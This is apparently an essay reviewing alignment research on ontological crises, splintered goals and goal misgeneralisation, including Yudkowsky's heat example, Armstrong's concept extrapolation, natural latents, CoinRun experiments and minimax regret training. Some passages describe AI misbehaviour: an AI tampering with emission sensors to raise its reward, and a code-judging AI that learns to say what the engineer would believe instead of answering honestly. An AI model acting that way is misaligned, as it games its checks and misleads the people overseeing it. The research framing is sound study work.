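Yudkowsky's main example is an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles bumping into each other gives them no warm feeling, and some may conclude in despair that heat doesn't really exist. Yudkowsky thinks this conclusion mixes the fact that heat consists of moving particles with the judgement that heat could be valuable only if it didn't consist of anything else. No experiment supports that judgement. He thinks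 they should value the motion as they valued the heat. Since they can't rewrite their emotions, he suggests they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they picture fast particles. They will then still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

If X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. An agent that valued carbon atoms arranged as diamond should therefore value six-proton nuclei, with their electrons, in the same arrangement. The agent can conclude from this rule that it should rebind its utility function, but it still needs a way to find the nuclei in its new model.

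Yudkowsky doesn't claim that consistency requires any of this. A confused person could end up valuing the motion of particles, or could stop caring about warmth altogether. Both outcomes are stable, because someone who no longer cares about warmth has no wish to start again. He instead appeals to the person who is still confused, arguing that it makes little sense to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. He also suggests that this person ask what they would have valued if they had always known the truth and nobody had told them to panic about it. Pettigrew's reason for abandoning an old probability has much the same form.

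The principle becomes less definite when the old value depended on a false theory. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that this fluid made warmth good. To rescue that belief, they would have to look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky finds it more natural to go back to how they felt about warmth before the theory and attach that feeling to the moving particles that actually make things warm. He gives similar advice to someone who defined goodness as whatever God wants and then stops believing in God.

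But going back to the underlying feelings can also lose something worth keeping. Arbital's example is Christian theology, which helped turn people against slavery. Someone who discarded every moral conviction with a factual mistake in its history might also discard the conviction that slavery is wrong. Yudkowsky leaves open which moral theories to preserve and which to rebuild from those feelings, so even a successful rescue can involve a choice.

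### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Physicists who study the nucleus also learn about neutrons. Most carbon nuclei have six, but carbon-14 has eight, which makes it heavier, though it forms the same chemical bonds. The full definition of the diamond maximizer's task counts carbon-14 as carbon, but its author knew about isotopes. The programmers of 1900 did not, so they could not have left an instruction about carbon-14.

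A chemist of their time would have recognised carbon by the way it bonds and by its atomic weight of about 12. Carbon-14 bonds like carbon but weighs about as much as ordinary nitrogen. It is also radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in roughly 5,700 years. Someone who wants a hard, clear stone for a few centuries has little reason to exclude carbon-14, but someone who wants diamonds that last for ever has a good reason to. An agent could know all these facts and still not know whether to count a carbon-14 atom.

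Yudkowsky sees the same difficulty in the moral status of chimpanzees. We are used to dealing with whole human minds, and our idea of a person fits them well. Once we describe minds as combinations of parts, we have to decide what to think of a mind with only some of those parts. In his example, chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and lack recursive language, which lets people put phrases inside other phrases. Even if we knew all the relevant facts about their brains, we would still have to decide how much to care about them.

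A programmer could easily make this decision without noticing. If they redefine "person" as a certain arrangement of brain regions, the definition will include or exclude chimpanzees even if nobody thought about them.

Yudkowsky therefore suggests separating a formal part of the problem from deciding the edge cases. The formal part is to work out how an agent would redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, or at least how it could attach its old goal to carbon-12. It also includes finding the edge cases, which somebody then has to decide.

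So a single change of model can pose both problems. An agent that believed in indivisible atoms has an ontological crisis when it learns about nuclei. Once it identifies carbon-12 nuclei as the old carbon atoms, it can value an ordinary diamond again. But its goal is still splintered over carbon-14, which bonds like carbon-12 but weighs more, so whether it counts as carbon depends on which property the agent uses. One could say that an old value settles a new case when every natural way of extending the value gives the same answer, which is true for carbon-12 but not for carbon-14.

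The two tasks are easy to separate here because carbon has an obvious typical form. About 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, and only about one atom in a trillion is carbon-14. Yudkowsky also considers people who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. Neither kind of heat is an edge case of the other. The old value would apply to both by default, but he accepts that people might reasonably change how they feel about one of them after learning how different the two are.

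### Honour and happiness

Armstrong thinks many of our most important concepts are more like the two kinds of heat than like carbon. In his 2020 post, he imagines that the ancient Greeks built an AI and Homer told it to increase people's honour. Honour has since splintered into reputation, integrity and other things, and Armstrong asks how Homer could best have prepared for this. He rules out telling Homer to use our concepts, because ours will splinter too.

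Armstrong expects this to happen to happiness. The happy people we know tend to have friends, good health, interesting thoughts and some freedom of action. They are also carbon-based, have a certain mix of hormones in their brains, and remember who they were yesterday. Armstrong is confident that being carbon-based doesn't matter. But he says the question of whether a being without continuous experience or a sense of identity could be happy "has no answer". People will decide whether to put such features under happiness or under some other concept, and he regards this as a choice rather than the solution to a well-defined problem.

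He still thinks some choices are better than others. Statues and written stories that depict happy people clearly shouldn't count as happiness. An AI that filled the world with cheerful statues would have made a mistake, even if nobody could say exactly where the concept of happiness ends.

Armstrong told AXRP that he doesn't believe in a "true essence of human value", so he thinks theory alone can't show whether attempts to extend human values must succeed or must fail. His example of a success is the move from the American declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women. He admits that this result may flatly contradict what the declaration's writers intended, but he sees a fairly straight line from one to the other. The example supports his claim that some extensions are better than others. It is weaker evidence that people can recognise the better ones in advance, because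 we judge the outcome by values it helped to produce.

*Arguments for moral indefinability* describes ways a moral theory might leave such questions open. It could be incomplete, neither endorsing nor rejecting some claim that matters morally. It could also be vague, endorsing an imprecise claim but rejecting every way of making it precise. For example, someone might accept that "happiness is good" but object to every exact definition of happiness.

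### Did doctors discover brain death or choose it?

The concept of death allows a closer test of Armstrong's view, because people have already had to extend the concept. When a transplant patient's heart stops during surgery, almost none of the reasons people had for fearing or grieving death apply, so under the old values the patient clearly did not die. Franklin and colleagues describe concept extrapolation as preserving as much of a concept's meaning as possible, and here nearly all of it is easy to preserve.

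Mechanical ventilators raised the harder question of whether a patient could be dead while their heart still beat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, advances in the 1950s could keep the heart and lungs working, and so sustain the rest of the body, after a brain injury that would previously have been lethal. Such a patient would never wake up but was warm and had a pulse. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Its motives included the rising cost of care, concern about treatment that did patients no good, and interest in transplanting organs, especially hearts.

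These motives support Armstrong's account. Costs and the need for organs are reasons to choose a particular definition of death, but they are not evidence of what people had meant by the word. McGee, Gardiner and Jansen defend brain death as the death of the human organism, but they think the defence succeeds only if we accept that we have slightly redefined death.

*Cerebral death* argues for the opposite view, that death always meant the loss of personhood and a stopped heart was only a criterion for recognising it. On this account, when medical advances made the old criterion unreliable, a new one based on the cerebrum let doctors apply the same concept correctly again.

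It is hard to show that the old concept of death meant the loss of personhood rather than the end of the body's life. Before ventilators, the two rarely happened far apart, so people could use the word correctly without having decided which it meant. *Cerebral death* gives a good reason to choose personhood, but past usage fits both readings about equally well, just as the objects in the rube factory fitted both "red" and "cube". Franklin and colleagues note that much of the legal work of parliaments consists of clarifying concepts when new situations arise; in such cases, everyone can at least see who made the choice.

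### Preferences that nobody has stated and preferences that nobody has

Armstrong distinguishes genuine preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally undefined. Suppose someone tells a robot to put one toy block on top of another, and it turns the first block upside down instead. The person can see at once that this is wrong but hadn't thought to rule it out, so more feedback will fix the problem.

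A preference can be strong and still undefined, and more feedback won't fix that, because people have no settled answer to give. Armstrong's slides on *“Generalised” models* give the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This person could have cared passionately about Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia, and found that they supported each other well enough. Yugoslavia broke up in the following decade, and the loyalties no longer went together. Asking in 1985 which one mattered most might have produced an answer, but the question could have created the preference it was supposed to reveal.

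Undefined cases can also be very important. Armstrong's favourite example is Abraham Lincoln's position at the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to forbid states to secede, but nobody had decided whether it allowed a president to stop them. Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it. Lincoln claimed war powers to prevent it. Both positions had some basis in existing law, and reading the law more carefully would not have settled the question.

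If later events help determine what people value, whoever controls those events can influence the result. *Our values are underdefined changeable and manipulable* points out that a powerful enough agent could manipulate our future values in this way. Preventing events from influencing our values would guard against this, but it would also leave those values undefined. An agent would be especially worrying if it assumed that every undefined preference already existed and was just unstated, since it might cause an answer and think it had discovered it.

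*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* gives a related reason to leave such decisions to people. If the truths about a subject fit together, a language model can make up for gaps in its training data by inferring some truths from others. Where values conflict and don't form a system, the model can infer less, so people have more to decide for themselves.

### Can people translate their values at all?

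Yudkowsky and Armstrong both assume that people can carry at least some of their values into a new model. Wei Dai questions this in a 2012 essay, using the example of a robot that collects spare change around a house. The robot's model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of them as input. A prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics. The utility function then receives particles instead of coins and returns an error, which crashes the robot.

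Wei Dai thinks that people are in a similar position but their values still work because they never fully adopted the new model. Our everyday picture contains the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic things. In this picture, pain belongs to a person, and someone can be selfish just by treating the object marked "self" differently. Physics doesn't mark anything as a self or as someone's pain. We keep the everyday picture and use physics when we need to predict something, without translating our values into its terms. For example, an engineer can use quantum mechanics without deciding which patterns of particles are painful.

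This is close to what Yudkowsky recommends for heat, where people keep their native feeling of warmth and learn when to apply it. But heat corresponds fairly simply to the motion of particles, and nobody has an equally clear rule for pain. Wei Dai expects this approach to fail in a future where people might have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. A commenter gave the example of someone who wants everyone's views to count equally and must then decide how to count minds that run on computers.

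Wei Dai also thinks people dismiss nihilism too quickly. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled way of translating their values. Since evolution assembled our everyday picture of the world piecemeal, there may be no sufficiently principled translation. Yudkowsky's principle doesn't refute this, because it is about what people should try to do, and Wei Dai doubts they can do it.

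A commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions. If the only requirement is that the robot still collect change in ordinary houses, a great many goals written in terms of particles would satisfy it. In the commenter's view, the danger comes from insisting that only one translation be possible. This seems to explain the despair, because someone who insists on a uniquely justified translation is no better off with ten equally good ones than with none. That kind of human crisis is therefore partly a case of splintering. The robot crashed for a different reason, which is that it had no procedure for finding even one translation.

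### Does a concept have a true boundary?

*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that factual concepts are not always easier to extend to new cases than happiness or pain. At a paragliding event, the organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without the local licence. Everyone could agree on the facts about this pilot, but the organisers still had to decide how to fit the pilot into their categories, which they did according to their goals.

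The write-up turns this into a puzzle about machines. Imagine a method that learns to answer a factual question, such as whether a diamond is in a vault, from easy cases that people have labelled. The method comes with two guarantees:

1. It never answers yes when the true answer is no.
2. It correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy ones.

The method can add the new case to the easy ones and run again. If it can always make further progress, it can stop only when it has answered every case. In very strange cases, though, the right answer depends on what people want from the concept, and the original labels covered only plain facts. According to the write-up, it is unclear how the method could have learned anything about people's values from those labels. The write-up concludes that such a method is probably impossible, but it offers no formal proof.

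One commenter showed that a method can keep improving forever without improving much overall. A program that sorts essays by topic, for example, could keep learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Others attacked the assumption that every case has a true answer. One proposed that the method answer "ambiguous" when, for example, someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it. A planner could still protect the diamond by choosing only plans that clearly keep it safe. Another pointed out that the write-up first excluded ambiguous questions and later relied on them.

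These objections seem to defeat the argument as it stands, since a method could extend a concept some way without extending it to everything. The reply was that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of people's values. The owner of a diamond won't mind if a machine turns it into its exact mirror image. If a surgical robot does the same to a dog, the dog will look healthy but starve, because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. The two changes are equally unfamiliar, and one is a disaster only because of what we value in dogs and diamonds.

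But the dog is a poor example of a concept without a true boundary, because its owner wants it to live and would reject the operation as soon as somebody explained what would happen. The owner already has a preference and just hasn't expressed it. A diamond ground to dust inside the vault is a better example. If the owner meant to sell the stone, the dust is clearly a loss. If the instruction was only to keep the diamond in the vault, and nobody had a further purpose in mind, the owner will have to decide whether the dust still counts as a diamond.

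## Does a remedy for one problem work on the other?

The owner of the crushed diamond can decide whether the dust still counts, but only if the machine guarding the vault stops to ask. Researchers have proposed several other remedies, usually for either undefined goals or ambiguous ones. If the same remedies worked on both, there would be less reason to distinguish the two problems.

### Goals that refer only to sensors

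An agent whose goal refers only to its sensor readings cannot have an ontological crisis, because every model it might adopt has to predict those readings. De Blanc still rejected this approach, because a reading is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post recommended it on the practical ground that many machine learning systems already work this way. The commenter also treated a loss of meaning as a failure of prediction, which experiments can reveal. If the model predicts that a thermometer will read 20°C and it reads 15°C, anyone can see the mistake, but nobody can check the true value of a hidden variable this way.

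This defence does not cover an example from Franklin and colleagues. An AI meant to reduce carbon emissions has a value function that rewards low concentrations of carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. The AI could score well by interfering with the sensors. Its predictions would all be correct and its goal well defined, but the carbon dioxide would still be in the air.

Armstrong treats this as a splintered reward, like the one for reports of red objects in the rube factory. Once the AI sees that the gas and the readings can diverge, it can ask which one its designers meant, or follow a built-in rule against tampering.

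"Carbon dioxide in the air" is a term in a model of the world, and a better theory of matter might not contain it. A goal about sensors is safe from ontological crises because it refers to nothing that a new theory could remove. For the same reason, a broken sensor can satisfy it as well as clean air can. Adding the gas to the goal fixes that problem but brings back the risk of an ontological crisis.

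Even this safety depends on keeping the same sensors. If engineers replace the ground sensors with a satellite, the old readings no longer exist, and the goal needs translating. De Blanc's method couldn't translate it, because it assumes that the sensors never change.

### Values at a high level of description

A goal can also refer to the world without mentioning its smallest parts. Nearly everything people value, such as friends, meals and houses, belongs to a high-level description of the world. These values don't depend on the low-level details, so they can survive large changes in what we believe about those details. For example, the discovery that atomic nuclei have parts gave people no reason to reconsider their affection for their dogs.

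Suppose s is a low-level state, h(s) is its high-level description, and the agent's utility is u(h(s)). If a new theory replaces s with s′, the agent needs a new link h′ from s′ to the high level, but u stays the same. For an agent that controls the temperature of a room, u would score temperatures, and only the rule for calculating temperature from the underlying physics would change. The agent still has to work out h′, but this is a smaller task, and it can check the result against a thermometer.

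This requires the agent to reason at several levels at once, which standard probability theory doesn't describe well. The levels seldom line up exactly and may contradict each other. For example, an engineer's model might treat a steel beam as uniform while a finer model shows a crack in it. Some contradictions are harmless approximations, but others mean one of the models is wrong, and the agent has to work out which kind it has found.

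The remedy doesn't help when the high level itself changes. Believing in a sister who never existed, blaming witches for disease and taking a ring for a corridor were all high-level mistakes. Goals also splinter mostly at this level. For example, death became ambiguous when surgeons learned to restart hearts, even though physics had not changed. Franklin and colleagues claim that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. If so, moving a goal up a level protects it from new physics but ties it to the kind of label that can splinter.

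Diamond illustrates this trade-off. To a jeweller, a diamond might be a hard, clear, rare stone from a mine. Synthetic diamonds are hard and clear but don't come from mines, so the jeweller has to decide whether they count. Arbital's definition, a carbon atom bound to four others, includes them. But an agent that stopped believing in carbon atoms could no longer apply that definition, though it could still use the jeweller's concept as well as before.

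### Quantities that different models share

If a goal has to survive a model that nobody has thought of yet, it would help to know which quantities that model is bound to contain. Wentworth and Lorell answer this for two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models may have entirely different latent variables. They pick two things that both agents can observe, X₁ and X₂, and set three conditions:

1. Agreement: both models assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
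2. Mediation: each agent's latent variable explains everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Once you know the latent variable, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
3. Redundancy: Alice could work out her latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A *natural latent* is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The theorem assumes agreement and mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

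The conditions are enough because Alice can get her variable from either observable, so it is information the observables share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain this information. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This is allowed, since once you know X₁, learning it again adds nothing. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

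Temperature is approximately a natural latent. When a gas has settled to an even temperature, you can estimate that temperature from either of two well-separated parts and get nearly the same answer, so the redundancy condition nearly holds. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one part from those in the other, so mediation nearly holds too. If an agent replaces its classical model with a quantum one that makes the same predictions about these two parts and explains what connects them, the temperature must be calculable, at least approximately, from the new model's latent variables. An agent with a goal about temperature would therefore have a quantity in the new model that the goal could refer to.

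Wentworth and Lorell also calculate how much accuracy the approximation loses in one case. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually match, since only a nearly fair coin is likely to give different majorities. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

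The models have to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so an atomic theory and a nuclear one could qualify if they made the same predictions about two ordinary lumps of coal. The theorem therefore has some use when one theory replaces another, as long as the old theory was right about something. It doesn't help with a goal about witches. It also proves only that the function exists, so the agent must still search the new model for it. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent.

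An exact natural latent can disappear when a correlation breaks. In the rube factory, let X₁ be an object's colour and X₂ its shape. The object's kind, rube or blegg, is an exact natural latent because either feature reveals the kind, and colour and shape are independent given the kind. Now suppose the factory's objects become 45% red cubes, 45% blue eggs, 5% red eggs and 5% blue cubes. An exact natural latent would have to be determined by colour alone and also by shape alone. Red cubes would have to share a value with red eggs, and red eggs with blue eggs, until every object had the same value. Such a variable couldn't explain why most red objects are cubes, so the new mix has no exact natural latent.

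Alice might now use colour as her latent variable while Bob uses shape. They agree about all the statistics, but knowing an object's shape leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its colour, nearly half as much as if you knew nothing about the object.

The agent could apply the theorem to the old stock only, where the kind is still a natural latent. But Wentworth and Lorell also prove that any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, as "red" and "cube" do on the old stock. The theorem can help an agent find its old concept in a new model, but it doesn't determine how the agent should count a red egg.

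### Asking and acting cautiously

When a goal has several natural extensions that disagree, Armstrong proposes that the AI ask a person which one is right. Answering takes time, so the AI should ask only when the disagreement matters. Until it gets an answer, it should act cautiously, and more so the worse the reward has splintered.

A method called *inverse reward design* gives one definition of caution. The AI lists the reward functions that fit its training, assumes the true one is among them, and chooses the action whose lowest score under any of them is highest. The next table applies this to three rules that all score a rube as 1 and a blegg as 0. The first counts red objects, the second is Armstrong's strange mixture, which gives red a negative weight, and the third weights all four features equally. Each entry shows how much one action changes the reward.

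| Action | Red only | Mixture | Equal weights | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in another rube | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paint a blegg red | +1 | −1 | +0.25 | −1 |
| Paint a rube blue | −1 | +1 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious AI brings in rubes and leaves the paint alone. It can still do useful work, because the rules give ordinary objects the same scores. To find out whether to paint, it can ask how much a red, furred, glowing egg is worth, because each of the three possible scores would identify the rule.

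If the list leaves out the true rule, the AI may confidently do something harmful. But if the list includes every rule that fits, one of them will take away a point for each rube that arrives after noon, and then even bringing in rubes has a bad worst case. So to be cautious and still useful, the AI needs some test of which rules are natural.

Armstrong also suggests a precaution that doesn't require a list, which is to reduce the AI's reward in situations that are improbable under its training model. This would discourage an AI that had learned to make people happy from replacing them with robots, since its training contained no such world. He concedes that the penalty is almost certainly too strict as it stands. Every situation in training dates from before training ended, so the AI would lose reward for doing anything afterwards. The designer can exempt features such as the date, but each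 exemption creates new ways for the AI to go wrong.

Both kinds of caution are harder to apply in an ontological crisis. The penalty depends on probabilities from the old model, which has none for states it doesn't contain. The worst-case rule needs candidate reward functions on the new model, and an agent that hasn't found a translation has none. It could get some from de Blanc's search, which found several local optima for the corridor. The agent could keep all the maps it finds and act only where they agree. On the ring, though, every map fails equally, so the agent would have nothing to compare.

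Asking the designers for guidance is also harder in an ontological crisis. An AI with a splintered goal can ask a short question that its designers understand, such as whether red eggs count. An agent that has replaced its model of physics may have to ask about states that nobody else can picture. As Arbital pointed out, it may also have to translate its old term for "the programmers" into the new model before it can find anyone to ask.

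The designer could define the programmers as the people who caused the agent's code to exist. This definition would survive a change in the agent's model of physics, but it could splinter, because the people who wrote the code may have left the company and those who now maintain it may want something else. The designer could instead tell the agent to obey whatever arrives through a certain keyboard. This goal is about a sensor and has the usual weakness of such goals, since anyone, including a robot, can type on the keyboard.

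Asking works best when the possible misunderstandings are already on a list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from a person's demonstrations. For each feature on its list, the robot simulates how much the feature would vary if the person cared about it and how much if they didn't. When the demonstrations give too little evidence to tell whether the person was indifferent to a feature or just hadn't shown that they cared, the robot asks about it directly and collects more demonstrations. This is a sensible way to find an ambiguity among known features, but the robot can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list.

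### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of such methods uses the computer game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In training the coin is always at the far right, so getting the coin and going to the right earn the same reward. When the coin is somewhere else, agents trained this way tend to run past it to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent is still competent in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a moved coin as its example.

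In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem with concept extrapolation. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent probably did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

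Their own agent used an algorithm called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). After the same kind of training, it explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two reward functions that fitted the training data. One corresponded to reaching the right and the other to getting the coin.

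The researchers then tried two ways of using the two reward functions. A "prudent" agent maximised their average. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, each typical of a high score under one of the functions, and picked the one with the coin, which supplied one bit of information. This second agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward.

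| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The ACE agent may have done better than the standard agent partly because it had extra practice. But in one level it also turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, which is better evidence that it had a different goal. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and without comparing it to an agent trained on moved coins, it is hard to know how many of those misses came from a lack of skill.

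Armstrong and colleagues wrote that the algorithm should solve many similar problems and could scale to a full solution, but one game is weak evidence for that. The algorithm was also proprietary, so other researchers could not examine it, and two of the five authors worked for Aligned AI, a company with an interest in the algorithm's success.

ACE had the advantage of working from screen images, where the coin is visible. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary CoinRun agent would detect when it needed help. They let it consult an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. In the simplest versions, the agent consulted the expert whenever its uncertainty about its next move was unusually high.

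Help always improved the results, but the agent mostly asked too late. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had failed to end. Detectors of unusual observations did somewhat better, but no better than an agent that asked at random moments.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the new levels to decide when to ask. This was a best case, since a designer wouldn't normally have those levels. A controller given the screen image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. The agent's internal representation apparently didn't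 include the coin.

This is a serious difficulty for Armstrong's trigger, because an AI can notice that "get the coin" and "go to the right" disagree only if its model contains both the coin and the right-hand side. An agent that ignored the coin in training has a single natural goal and no reason to ask which goal was intended. It resembles AIXI-atomic in this respect, although its problem is an ambiguous goal rather than a missing object.

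### Choosing between goals that agree in training

A designer could avoid the need for questions by training the agent on enough cases where the goals disagree, but such cases are often too rare in ordinary training. Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 of reward on average, and training may stop before it corrects such a small loss.

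In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied a training method that gives rare failures more weight. An agent's *regret* in a maze is the difference between the best possible score and its own. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps showing it mazes with the cheese somewhere else, where its regret can be as high as 1. The researchers proved that an agent trained to within a small margin of the ideal would stay within that margin of the best possible score on any mixture of the available mazes, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

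In two of the three simulated worlds they tested, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. The regret methods usually needed fewer such levels. The most flexible adversary succeeded in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but only when it was given the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests.

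The method also needs a correct reward in the cases that separate the goals, so somebody must already have decided that cheese in the middle of the maze counts. That decision is easy for mazes, but it is the difficult part for a red egg or a patient on a ventilator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave to future work goals that are underspecified in rare cases. The method is even further from handling a change of world model, because its guarantee covers only the kinds of level the designer specified.

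If nobody can supply a reward for the unusual cases, a designer might at least predict which goal the agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Most then had a second round of training with a different object. The researchers gave every agent a choice between the objects in each of 276 pairs, many of which it had never seen.

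The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs the researchers had held back. Shape generally mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on red crosses would tend to prefer a black cross to a red ring. Goals from the first round often persisted through the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences substantially. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted preferences from an agent's training history. A designer could use such a model to choose a better order of training, but would first have to decide whether the agent should pursue shape or colour.

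Feedback also has a limit. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, all correctly because they are easy. Like the reporter in the example of the filmed diamond, the AI could learn to answer honestly or to say what the engineer would think. The two kinds of answer differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

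They prove that if a training method doesn't favor any of the agents that do perfectly in training over the others, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the outcome is worse, because every agent that does perfectly must then be an imitator. The first result shows only that the wrong goal is possible, not how likely it is, and it wouldn't apply to a method that inspected the agent's internal workings as well as its answers. It also doesn't conflict with minimax regret training, which depends on examples where the two goals earn different rewards.

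In their proof, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The AI therefore has nothing to translate, but its goal is still ambiguous, so even a perfect solution to ontological crises would not resolve this kind of splintering. They set aside the case where the variables differ, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's model. An agent with a question about the nonexistent sister would face this problem.

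None of these experiments replaces an agent's model of the world. The CoinRun agents see the same kind of screen before and after the coin moves. Brown and Young tested their agents with a colour and two shapes not seen in training, but a green ring is still a coloured shape in a maze. To test replacement, researchers would have to write a goal in terms of one model, give the agent another model with different basic objects, and see whether it still did what the designer wanted. This would be hard with agents like these, because nobody writes their goals in terms of a model. De Blanc's corridor still seems to be the closest to such a test, but it is a calculation about nine states in all, with a goal that the agent could recognise by sight in both models.
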